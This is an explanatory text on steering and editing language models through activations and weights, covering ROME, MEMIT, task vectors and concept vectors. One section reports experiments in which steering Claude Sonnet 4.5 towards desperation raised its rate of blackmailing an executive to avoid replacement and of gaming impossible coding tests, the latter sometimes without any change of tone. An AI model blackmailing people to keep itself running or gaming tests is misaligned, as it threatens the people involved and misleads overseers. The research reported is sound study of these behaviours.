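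**Strength.** The same value of α can make a small change in one study and a large one in another, because vectors differ in length and residual streams differ in size. Turner and colleagues multiplied a raw difference between activations, usually by less than 15. Other methods first rescale the vector to length 1. Sofroniew and colleagues express strength as a fraction of the residual stream's average length at that layer, which makes settings easier to compare across layers and models. For example, if the average length is 80, a strength of 0.05 adds a vector of length 4.

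People try a range of strengths for the change to the activations and check both the target behaviour and the rest of the text. A change that is too weak has no effect, and one that is too strong produces repetition or nonsense. There may not always be a useful range in between.

### Four ways to edit

Adding a fixed vector moves every activation by the same amount, even when the text already has the desired property. Three other operations make a change that depends on the current activation.

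**Clamping** sets a sparse-autoencoder feature to a chosen value. If the feature's current activity is f, its direction is d and the chosen value is c, then

h′ = h + (c − f)d

To hold a feature at a chosen strength, the program adds or subtracts the difference between that strength and the current one. In 2024, Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, and its answers kept mentioning the bridge.

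**Projection** removes a direction. With u as the steering vector rescaled to length 1,

h′ = h − (h · u)u

This edit removes the activation's component along u, so later layers cannot use that direction to detect whether the text had the property. The same information may still be available elsewhere.

**Conditional steering** adds the vector only when a test succeeds. The test can be a probe on the same activation:

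```
def add_if(vector, alpha, w, b):
    def hook(module, inputs, output):
        h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
        on = (h @ w + b > 0).unsqueeze(-1)
        h = h + alpha * vector * on
        return (h,) + output[1:] if isinstance(output, tuple) else h
    return hook
```

This hook checks each position separately, much as Troshin and colleagues' classifier does before each sampling step.

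The two restaurant reviews from the patching example show how the operations differ. After "delicious", the toy model's final vector was (1, 0.5), and after "disgusting" it was (0.4, 1.2). Suppose that a sparse autoencoder has one feature for each of the two numbers. The logits are in the order "good", "fine", "bad":

| Edit | After "delicious" | After "disgusting" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 | 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 |
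| Add 0.5v | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 | −0.2, 1.6, 3.4 |
| Clamp the second feature to 2 | 2.0, 3.0, 4.0 | 0.8, 2.4, 4.0 |
| Project out v | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.6, 1.6, 1.6 |
| Subtract 0.5v if the second number is larger | 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 | 1.8, 1.6, 1.4 |

Projection leaves the toy model with no preference after either review, because its only information about sentiment lay along v. The conditional edit changes the verdict on the disgusting soup and leaves the other review untouched. But this edit depends on its test, so a probe that misclassifies sarcasm would trigger it on the wrong texts.

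### One recipe for 512 concepts

Most early studies covered a few properties. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, which *Science* published in February 2026, applied one procedure to 512 concepts in five classes. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* gives examples: fears (of marriage, insects or buttons), experts (a medievalist), moods (boastful, detachedly amused), attachments to places (Boston, Kuala Lumpur) and personas (Ada Lovelace).

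The researchers collected activations from prompts with and without a concept. For the fear of marriage, they told the model to speak as someone with that fear and then asked for its thoughts on a general statement, such as "Life is what you make of it". For comparison, they asked about a statement without that instruction.

They then trained a recursive feature machine, a detector that also identifies which directions matter to its predictions. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, an earlier version of the study, set out the steps for one layer:

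1. Fit a function that predicts from an activation whether the concept is present. It bases its prediction on how close the new activation is to each training example.
2. At each training example, calculate the function's gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the activation would raise the prediction fastest.
3. Multiply each gradient by itself to form a table of products, g gᵀ, and average the tables into a matrix M.
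4. Use M to measure distance, so that differences along the important directions count for more, and fit the function again.
5. After a few rounds, take the top eigenvector of M, which is the direction along which the prediction changes most.

If the labels in the toy model depended only on the second number minus the first, every gradient and the top eigenvector would lie along (−1, 1). On real activations, the detector can follow curved boundaries that a linear probe would miss. The result is still an ordinary vector, which the program adds after each block at every position.

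According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, finding and applying a concept took under a minute on one graphics processor and required fewer than 500 examples. The method worked in Chinese and Hindi as well as English, and steering improved a model's translation of Python code into C++. Beaglehole and colleagues had also steered models towards Shakespearean English and combined concepts by adding their vectors.

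In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tested the same 512 concepts on Llama-3.1-8B and found that the original procedure steered fewer than half of them. The problem was the token from which it read the activations.

Llama's chat template ends each prompt with four tokens: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. All four come after the user's text, so any of them can carry information about it. The original study used the closing marker. Davarmanesh and colleagues compared the alternatives, and also tried choosing a token separately for each block by finding the one that paid most attention to the instruction. The table shows the percentage of concepts they steered successfully:

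| Concept class | Closing marker | Opening marker | Token chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 10.3 | 74.5 | 72.7 |
| Places | 20.0 | 76.7 | 77.9 |
| Personas | 62.5 | 46.4 | 62.7 |
| Experts | 54.7 | 36.3 | 78.6 |
| Moods | 99.0 | 72.5 | 99.0 |
| Average | 49.3 | 61.3 | 78.2 |

The model, prompts and training method were the same throughout. Someone who tried only the closing marker might have concluded that Llama had no usable direction for most fears.

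Davarmanesh and colleagues raised the success rate to about 95 percent with two further changes. They labelled each prompt with the amount of attention to the instruction, rather than with 1 or 0, because the same instruction can affect some prompts more than others. They also steered only the blocks where this attention was significantly high. A failed attempt to steer a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a direction for it.

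### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether steering changes a model's decisions as well as its writing style and topic. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, with characters who felt that emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the residual stream over its stories, starting from the 50th token, by which point the emotion should have been clear. They then subtracted the average over all the emotions to isolate what was specific to that one.

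Some of the resulting vectors also responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran the model on transcripts with no emotional content, found the directions in which its activations varied most, and projected those directions out of the vectors. A quick check with the logit lens showed that the "desperate" vector raised the scores of "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt".

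The researchers then steered the model during two kinds of test. In the first, the model works as a company's email assistant and learns that another system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. They measured how often the model tried to blackmail him. They used an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the test too often to attempt blackmail.

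The second kind of test asked for code that no honest solution could make pass. In one task, a function had to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast. The test lists all had evenly spaced numbers, so the model could cheat by using a formula that works only for such lists. The table shows the rates for one blackmail scenario and for the list task at a strength of 0.05:

| Steering | Blackmail | Gaming the list test |
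|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven coding tasks, the rate of gaming the tests rose from about 5 percent with the "desperate" vector at −0.1 to about 70 percent at +0.1. A push of the same size in the opposite direction made the model behave better, which is important evidence that the bad behavior wasn't just the result of a strong disturbance. The "desperate" direction was also more active in versions of the blackmail prompt that led to more blackmail without any steering.

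Steering can improve one behaviour while worsening another, and its effects can change with strength. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether the emotion is pleasant. Anger raised the blackmail rate most at a strength of about 0.025. At 0.1, the model instead exposed the affair to the whole company, giving up its leverage over the executive. "Calm" reduced blackmail and cheating, but "calm", "happy" and "loving" all made the model more likely to agree with users' mistaken beliefs.

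One user in these tests believed their paintings predicted the future. The unsteered model politely suggested coincidence and proposed a way to check. With the "loving" vector at 0.1, it told the user to treat the ability as a gift.

Steering could also affect the model's decisions without changing the tone of its text. When the researchers added the "desperate" vector in the list task, the model cheated in calm, ordinary language, so a reader judging by tone would have missed it. When they steered it away from "calm", it used capital letters and made remarks about cheating.

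Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns functional emotions and stress that they don't imply the model feels anything. The experiments rely only on the narrower claim that Claude has directions for emotion concepts and that these directions affect its behaviour.

### Steering with a single number

A typical steering vector changes every number in the residual stream. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, asked whether all those changes help. Their starting point is that a matrix multiplication can be written as a sum over its columns:

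Wx = x₁ × (column 1) + x₂ × (column 2) + …

Changing one number in x therefore adds a multiple of one column to the output. Each column makes some tokens more likely and others less likely, so a vector that changes thousands of numbers mixes useful effects with harmful ones.

They tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat with yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset. The unsteered model answered 70.52 percent correctly. Steering all 128 numbers of one attention head with an existing method raised this to 73.70 percent, but steering number 84 alone raised it to 74.53 percent. Steering four helpful numbers together raised accuracy further, and adding two harmful ones reduced the gain.

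The single-number result is less impressive than it looks. Feng and colleagues tried 32 of the head's 128 numbers, and the best of those results will be partly due to luck. On a question whose answer was yes, number 84 raised "yes" and lowered "no", so part of the improvement could come from correcting a general lean towards "no" rather than from better understanding of the questions.

The full method chooses at most 100 activations across the model. For each one, it counts how often the value is higher for a good answer than for the matching bad one. An activation that is higher in 90 of 100 pairs gets a score of 0.9, and the program multiplies it by 1 + 0.9α instead of adding a constant. Activations that are usually lower for good answers shrink in the same way. An activation near zero hardly changes, so the size of the edit depends partly on the input.

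In a 2026 search for small edits, researchers pushed each of the 442,368 neurons in one model's feed-forward parts, one at a time, first up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" after each change. A neuron here is one number in the long vector between the two feed-forward matrices. Of the 884,736 replies, 34,220 (about 4 percent) described the speaker as someone or something other than an AI, and another 35,074 went off topic.

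Changing one neuron can be a large intervention. The second feed-forward matrix turns the neuron's activation into a full vector that the block adds to the residual stream, and a large enough change in activation can move the stream as far as any ordinary steering vector. The sweep shows that some directions already in a model's weights can change its stated identity, without constructing a vector from examples.

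## Editing the weights

A weight edit uses a formula or simple arithmetic to change numbers in the model's matrices. The change stays in the model, whereas a steering vector works only while a program keeps adding it.

| | Where the change comes from | How long it lasts | Does it travel with the saved file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation edit | a vector or rule that code applies on every run | while the hook stays attached | no |
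| Fine-tuning | many small training steps on examples | until someone changes the weights again | yes |
| Weight edit | a calculation from activations or existing weights | until someone changes the weights again | yes |

After a weight edit, `model.save_pretrained("edited-gpt2")` writes a new safetensors file with the same tensor names and shapes as the original. Any program that runs the original can run the edited version at the same speed, including inference engines that don't support hooks.

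Weight editing overlaps a little with fine-tuning. Some editing methods use gradient descent to find a target vector, and others start from already fine-tuned models. In both cases, though, a calculation produces the final weights.

### The smallest change that stores a new fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one fact at a time. For example, it can make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle.

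ROME edits W, the second matrix of one feed-forward part, and treats it as a memory. Its input is a key that identifies a subject, such as the Space Needle, and its output is a value that encodes what the model has learned about that subject. These keys and values are separate from the ones in attention. The method assumes that training has fitted W to map many stored keys k₁, k₂ and so on to their values with the smallest possible squared error.

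The edit adds a matrix Δ so that one key k produces a new value v. Many matrices would do this. ROME chooses the one that least disturbs the outputs for the stored keys, which means minimising

‖Δk₁‖² + ‖Δk₂‖² + …

The solution takes four steps:

1. Let r = v − Wk, the difference between the new value and the current one. The edit must satisfy Δk = r.
2. Let C be the sum of kᵢkᵢᵀ over the stored keys, known as the key covariance. A row d of Δ then contributes d · Cd to the disturbance, and d · k must equal the matching entry of r.
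3. Minimising d · Cd under that condition gives Cd = λk for some number λ, so d = λC⁻¹k. Every row of Δ is therefore a multiple of the same vector, u = C⁻¹k.
4. The condition in step 2 fixes each multiple as the entry of r divided by u · k.

Together, the rows give

Δ = r uᵀ ÷ (u · k)

A matrix whose rows are all multiples of one vector has rank one, which explains the method's name. For any other input q, the edit changes the output by r × (u · q) ÷ (u · k), so the side effect depends on how much q overlaps with u.

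A two-number example shows both the edit and its side effect. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged. The key is k = (1, 0), the new value is v = (0, 1), and C is also the identity. Then r = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1) and u = (1, 0), so

```
W = | 1  0 |     Δ = | -1  0 |     W + Δ = | 0  0 |
    | 0  1 |         |  1  0 |             | 1  1 |
```

| Input | Output before | Output after |
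|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |

The edit stores the new value without changing the output for (0, 1), but it also changes the output for (1, 1) because that input overlaps with the edited key.

The covariance matters when some keys are more common than others. Suppose (1, 1) appears three times among the stored keys and (0, 1) once. The formula now gives a matrix with rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). It still sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), but (1, 1) only moves to (0.75, 1.25). The rarer key (0, 1) moves farther, to (0.75, 0.25), because the formula gives it less weight. ROME can reduce the total disturbance, but it can't always avoid it.

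In GPT-2, the edit itself takes a few lines once a program has k, v and C:

```
part = model.transformer.h[5].mlp.c_proj
W, b = part.weight.data, part.bias.data
u = torch.linalg.solve(C, k)
r = v - (k @ W + b)
W += torch.outer(u, r) / (u @ k)
```

GPT-2 stores this matrix with its rows and columns swapped, so the code multiplies in the opposite order from the formula.

The rank-one structure of the change can also reveal that someone has edited the model. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains how to use this structure to identify which layers they edited with ROME.

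### Choosing the key and the value

To find the key for a subject, ROME runs the model on short random texts that end with the subject's name. It reads the input to W at the name's last token and averages the results. It estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

Gradient descent then searches for the value, an output vector that makes the model predict "Paris" after "The Space Needle is in the city of" while keeping its predictions after "The Space Needle is a" close to the original. The second condition helps the model keep treating the Space Needle as a tower. The search changes only the vector, which the formula then writes into the weights.

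Meng and colleagues chose the layer with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that adds noise to the subject's token embeddings. On 1,000 statements, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. They then restored the original outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward outputs in the middle of the network recovered up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

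They tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that they built for this purpose. A good edit should make the false answer more probable than the true one, even when the prompt uses different words. It should also leave similar subjects alone. These are the percentages of GPT-2 XL's answers that met each condition:

| Method | Edited prompt | Rephrased prompt | Similar subjects |
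|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Plain fine-tuning spread the new answer to subjects it didn't apply to, and the limited version often failed when the wording changed. ROME mostly avoided both problems. Meng and colleagues used it to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine in a model. Afterward, the model's text credited Curie with inventing the first vaccine, while its description of the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer didn't change.

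### Where a fact is and where to edit it

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where the model stores facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this one fact at a time, using 652 facts that GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, already stated correctly. For each fact, they traced its location and then tried ROME at nine layers.

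Edits did not work noticeably better at the layers where tracing found the fact. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8 percent.

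These percentages need careful interpretation because much of the variation between layers probably comes from the last one. At every other tested layer, ROME achieved an average of more than 96 percent of the possible improvement. This supports the main finding, since an edit that works at almost any layer can't show where the fact was stored. Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other editing methods, models and measures of success.

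One likely explanation is that all layers add to the same residual stream, so a large enough addition at one layer can outweigh the old fact, whichever layers it came from. Causal tracing can still show how a model recalls a fact, but it doesn't identify the best place to overwrite it.

### Thousands of facts at once

ROME applies each edit to a matrix that earlier edits have already changed. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT to calculate many edits together. If the columns of K are the new keys and the columns of R are the differences between new and current values, the change to one matrix is

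Δ = R Kᵀ (C₀ + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is the average covariance of ordinary keys multiplied by a number, typically 15,000, that sets how strongly the formula preserves existing knowledge. ROME always produces the exact new value, but MEMIT can fall short of it because it balances new facts against old ones. In the two-number example, with C₀ as the identity, MEMIT would send (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), only halfway to its target.

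MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, which keeps each change small. In GPT-J, it edits layers 3 to 8. The first layer supplies a sixth of the missing vector, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last layer supplies the rest. The program reruns the model after each step because an edit at one layer changes the inputs to the next.

The following results come from 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J. The fluency score drops when the text becomes repetitive.

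| Method | Edited prompt | Rephrased prompt | Similar subjects | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 294 |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 590 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 620 |

ROME worked well for 10 edits but began to decline at 32. At 10,000, its scores were about 50 percent, no better than guessing, since each test compares only two answers. MEMIT handled all 10,000 edits, but the model's score on similar subjects fell by 10 points, and the editing took 7.4 hours, compared with 29 minutes for fine-tuning.

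### Adding and subtracting fine-tuned models

ROME and MEMIT need a specific subject and a specific answer, so they don't suit general behaviours such as rudeness. Task arithmetic, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced, works on the whole model. It subtracts a model's original weights θ from its weights after fine-tuning. The difference, τ, is a task vector, which can then change the original model:

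θ′ = θ + λτ

Adding the task vector to the original weights with a scale of λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model, while λ = −1 moves each weight just as far in the opposite direction. For example, if fine-tuning raised a weight from 0.20 to 0.23, subtracting the task vector from the original weights lowers it from 0.20 to 0.17.

Ilharco and colleagues used subtraction to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. They first fine-tuned it on toxic online comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8 to 57 percent. Subtracting the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights lowered the share to 0.8 percent. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose slightly on Wikipedia articles, from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments instead left 1.8 percent of outputs toxic. A random change of the same size had no effect.

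Adding task vectors can combine skills. In tests on image classifiers, a model with two task vectors added kept an average of 98.9 percent of the accuracy of two separate specialist models. A model with all eight vectors kept 91.2 percent. The vectors in these tests were nearly at right angles to each other, which *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies as an important condition for adding them without interference. Even then, adding the weights may not add the behaviours exactly, because the network's computation is nonlinear.

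Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, applied the method to personality. They fine-tuned ten copies of Llama-3.1-8B, each on dialogues showing a high or low level of one of five traits, such as extraversion, and subtracted the original weights from those of each copy. By changing λ, they could move the model's agreeableness score between 1.1 and 4.9 on a five-point scale. A method that adjusted individual neuron activations could move it only between 3.0 and 4.2.

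Combining all five traits was harder. The model followed instructions less well when the multipliers added up to more than 2, so Sun and colleagues limited each to 0.4. The correlation between intended and measured trait levels was then 0.58 when they simply added the vectors. It rose to 0.65 when they randomly dropped half of each vector's changes and doubled the rest to reduce interference. Plain prompts describing the personality reached 0.83.

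### Subtracting opposite behaviours

A task vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed. A model trained on toxic comments also learns how long online comments are and what they tend to be about. Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger introduced a way to remove some of this in 2025, called contrastive weight steering. It fine-tunes one copy of the model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, then adds the difference to the original:

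θ′ = θ + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

Changes that both copies share cancel out, much as averaging over contrasting pairs cancels irrelevant differences in a steering vector.

*Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with ordinary task vectors, activation steering and a new method that needs no fine-tuning. The new method takes a mean-difference steering vector s, rescales it to length 1, and adds a multiple of s gᵀ to an attention part's output matrix. The vector g comes from the directions to which the matrix responds most strongly, with signs chosen so that a typical input pushes the output towards s. This change has rank one, like a ROME edit, but it affects the model's behaviour in general.

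An AI judge rated how strongly Llama-3.1-8B's answers showed each trait, from 0 to 100. The second number in each table cell is the percentage of GSM8K word problems the edited model solved.

| Method | Evil | Hallucinating | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 / 77 | 17 / 77 | 4 / 77 |
| Activation steering | 14 / 76 | 62 / 73 | 64 / 75 |
| Training-free weight edit | 63 / 76 | 99 / 73 | 95 / 75 |
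| Task vector | 96 / 60 | 95 / 76 | 90 / 76 |
| Contrastive weight steering | 91 / 74 | 99 / 36 | 87 / 77 |

All three weight edits changed Llama's behaviour more than activation steering did, though activation steering matched the training-free edit for sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B. Contrastive weight steering barely changed arithmetic scores in two of the three cases but halved the score in the third.

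To suppress the traits, Perin and colleagues reversed each edit at the same strength. Contrastive weight steering then nearly eliminated hallucination in Llama, but the model solved only 0.3 percent of the word problems. The researchers had chosen that strength for increasing the trait, so a weaker edit might have done less damage. Still, a low score for the unwanted behaviour isn't enough to judge an edit, because a model that has lost basic abilities may also score low.

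Editing only part of the network is another way to reduce side effects. In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) wanted models to refuse more harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. For each kind of harm, they estimated which feed-forward channels most affected whether the model refused or complied. They then fine-tuned two copies in opposite directions, changing only those channels, which held less than 5 percent of the parameters.

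For requests about crime, Llama-3.1-8B refused 42.2 percent of harmful prompts and 1.2 percent of harmless ones before editing. The restricted edit raised these rates to 83.6 and 2.6 percent. With an unrestricted edit to the same type of matrix, the model refused 86.0 percent of harmful prompts, but also 15.4 percent of harmless ones.

Choosing the location carefully helped here, unlike in Hase and colleagues' tests. The two results are compatible because a new fact can be written into many layers, while a smaller set of changes still does less unintended damage. But the advantage wasn't consistent. For sexual content, the restricted edit made the same model refuse 7.2 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 3.8 percent without the restriction, while it refused harmful prompts at almost the same rate.

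### Facts that should change too

If the Space Needle moved to Paris, it would also be in France, and Seattle would no longer have it as a landmark. A ROME edit doesn't account for these consequences. It changes the output only for inputs that overlap with u, and a question about Seattle may produce a very different key. In the two-number example, the edit doesn't change the output for (0, 1), which is right if (0, 1) stands for an unrelated subject but wrong if it stands for a fact that should have changed too.

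Meng and colleagues note that MEMIT has to store a statement and its reverse separately, such as "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook", and ROME has the same limitation.

Researchers call these consequences ripple effects. Cohen and colleagues' RippleEdits test (2024) checks whether an edit carries over to facts that follow logically, to questions that combine the new fact with another one, and to other names for the subject. It also checks that other facts stay the same when they should. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that the test scores ripple effects only for edits that succeeded, so a method that fails on all the difficult edits is tested only on the easier ones and may look better than it is. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) looks for ways to predict ripple effects.

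An edit can also produce the right answer for the wrong reason. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found that edited models tended to give the same answer regardless of whether the edited statement or the question contained "not". Such an edit may have tied the answer to the subject's name without changing what the model treats as true. The usual tests with rephrased prompts would miss this because the correct answer is the same for every prompt.

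Methods that turn a whole prompt into a weight change are also sensitive to wording. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) ran Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, with and without an instruction. They then used least squares to find weight changes that made the model behave as if it had the instruction. This worked perfectly for adding or multiplying short lists of numbers. It also stored invented pairs of words, with 100 percent recall for four pairs and 91 percent for 32. But recall fell sharply when the questions followed a different pattern from the one used to compute the edit. The model correctly named a country's capital 79.0 percent of the time with the instruction and 47.6 percent with the edit.

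### One edit after another

Keeping a model up to date would require new edits every week, and each would act on the results of the last. The two-number example shows how this can go wrong. The first edit accidentally sent (1, 1) to (0, 2). Suppose that someone uses ROME again to restore its old output, (1, 1), still with C as the identity. The matrix becomes

```
| 0.5  0.5 |
| 0.5  0.5 |
```

The repair works for (1, 1), but (1, 0) now produces (0.5, 0.5), so half of the first edit is gone. The matrix also maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the same output. Solving for both conditions at once would have given rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which satisfy both exactly. Calculating edits as a batch has this advantage, but it doesn't help with facts learned after the batch was made.

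The damage in real models can be sudden. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied edits to GPT-J one at a time. At first the model slowly lost other facts, including earlier edits, and then a single further edit could make it collapse. The gradual phase lasted much longer with MEMIT than with ROME, though some MEMIT edits failed even before the collapse. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) found that just a few edits can ruin a model.

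*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested whether newer methods had solved this. It took up to 1,000 questions that the models had answered incorrectly, edited in the correct answers one after another, and checked the results under conditions closer to ordinary use. Models edited with FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, gave the new answers 40.5 percent of the time, compared with an average of 9.3 percent across the other methods.

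## Where sampling settings, activation edits and weight edits coincide

Sampling settings use only the finished logits, while edits to activations or weights change what the network computes. Internal edits therefore seem to be a different kind of control and to allow results that no sampling setting can produce.

The argument for this view fails for some operations, including temperature. The toy model does fit the view, because a small steering vector can make "bad" the most probable word and no temperature can.

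### Temperature as a weight edit

With U as the unembedding and h as the final normalised vector, dividing the logits by T gives

(U × h) ÷ T = (U ÷ T) × h

so a program can divide every number in the unembedding by T, save the model and sample from it at a temperature of 1. Apart from rounding, the edited model gives the same probabilities as the original at temperature T. In the toy model, a T of 2 changes the row for "good" from (2, 0) to (1, 0) and halves the other rows too. The probabilities become 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25, as they did at temperature 2.

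GPT-2 uses one matrix for both its embedding and its unembedding, so dividing `lm_head.weight` would also shrink the vectors that enter the first layer. Scaling the final normalisation avoids this:

```
T = 2.0
model.transformer.ln_f.weight.data /= T
model.transformer.ln_f.bias.data /= T
```

This divides the vector that reaches the unembedding by T, which divides the logits by T as well. Dividing the residual stream by T just before the final normalisation would have almost no effect, because the normalisation restores the vector's size.

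### Logit bias as a steering vector

In the toy model, adding the steering vector (−1, 1) at a strength of 0.5 just before the unembedding changes the logits of "good", "fine" and "bad" by −1, 0 and +1 for every text. A logit bias with those three values has the same effect.

In GPT-2, adding a vector after the final normalisation has the same effect as a logit bias. A program can add the vector with a hook, or change the weights with `model.transformer.ln_f.bias.data += alpha * v`. Logit bias is more flexible because it can set all 50,257 numbers independently, while a vector of 768 numbers can produce only the combinations that the unembedding allows.

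If the program adds the vector before the final normalisation, the match breaks down. Suppose that the toy model divides its last vector by the root mean square of its entries (the square root of their average square). Two texts produce vectors that point in the same direction but differ in length:

| Last vector | Logits before the edit | Logits after adding (−0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 2.53, 1.90, 1.26 | 1.26, 1.90, 2.53 |
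| (4, 2) | 2.53, 1.90, 1.26 | 2.30, 1.97, 1.64 |

The edit puts "bad" first for one text and leaves "good" first for the other. No rule that uses only the logits could do this, because the two texts have the same logits before the edit. The vector's length affects the result of the edit, but it can't be worked out from the original logits because the normalisation removes it.

### When a constant vector equals a bias

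Changing a feed-forward layer's bias can replace a hook that adds the same vector at every position. Many hooks add a vector only at generated tokens, however, and a bias change cannot reproduce this because it also applies to the prompt.

The choice of positions can matter a great deal. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, tested this with LoRA adapters, which add the product of two thin trained matrices to a weight matrix. Across 18 models and six tasks, adapters active only on the input tokens kept 83 percent of the accuracy gained from training, compared with 12 percent for adapters active only on the answer tokens.

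The bias also has to be in the right place. Thirteen of the 18 models have no biases in their blocks, and the other five have them only on attention's queries, keys and values. Changing each of these has a different effect:

- **Value bias.** The attention shares add up to 1, so the attention part's output shifts by the same vector at every position. The feed-forward part of the same block then reads the shifted stream, and its response depends on the text.
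- **Key bias.** In a model such as GPT-2, this adds the same amount to all of a query's attention scores, and softmax cancels it. In models that rotate queries and keys according to position, it does change the shares.
- **Query bias.** This changes the attention shares by amounts that depend on the text.

Gröger and colleagues prove that in a standard block design, used by 16 of the 18 models, no change to a block's attention parameters has the same effect as adding a constant vector to the block's output. Getting that effect in Llama requires adding a bias to the code or keeping the hook. When Mazzawi and colleagues tested storing new facts in Gemma, they instead folded the vector into the last matrix of the feed-forward part.

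### Truncation has no linear equivalent

A top-k of 2 removes "bad" from the toy model's choices after the review with "delicious", and "good" after the one with "disgusting". A fixed logit bias can't reproduce this, because a bias large enough to rule out a word rules it out for every text.

More complicated linear edits can't reproduce top-k or top-p sampling either. Top-k and top-p set some tokens' probabilities to exactly zero, but linear edits produce finite logits, and softmax gives every token with a finite logit some probability. A tiny change in a logit can also decide whether top-k or top-p keeps a token.

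Even so, truncation uses only the logits. A hook on `lm_head` could set every logit outside the top k to minus infinity, with the same result as the ordinary top-k setting. Using a hook therefore doesn't make something an internal intervention in any important sense.

### DoLa: reading the layers to choose a token

In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced decoding by contrasting layers, a method that reads a model's internal states without changing them and aims to make its answers more factual. They noticed that when LLaMA-7B, an early open-weight model from Meta, predicted names and dates, its predictions were still changing in the last few layers, while its predictions for words such as "was" and "the" settled around the middle layers. In their illustration, the wrong answer "Seattle" is about equally likely at every layer, while the right answer "Olympia" becomes more likely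 in the later ones.

The program chooses each token in four steps:

1. Apply the unembedding to the residual stream at several earlier layers, as the logit lens does.
2. Find the layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence.
3. Give each token the score log(final probability ÷ probability at that layer).
4. Remove tokens with less than a tenth of the highest final probability, and turn the remaining scores into probabilities with softmax.

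Without the cutoff in step 4, a token whose probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million would get a very high score.

In the toy model without normalisation, suppose that two texts end with the same logits, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, but differ one layer earlier. If DoLa compares the final layer with that one, the results are:

| Vector one layer earlier | Logits at that layer | Probabilities of "good", "fine" and "bad" under DoLa |
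|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.6) | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 | 0.64, 0.26, 0.11 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 1.8, 1.0, 0.2 | 0.24, 0.32, 0.44 |

DoLa ranks "good" higher in one case and "bad" higher in the other, although the final logits are identical, so it is not a sampling setting in the usual sense. It also isn't an activation edit, because the layers compute the same vectors for a given text with or without DoLa. Troshin and colleagues' classifier, which uses the residual stream to determine when to sample, also falls between the two categories.

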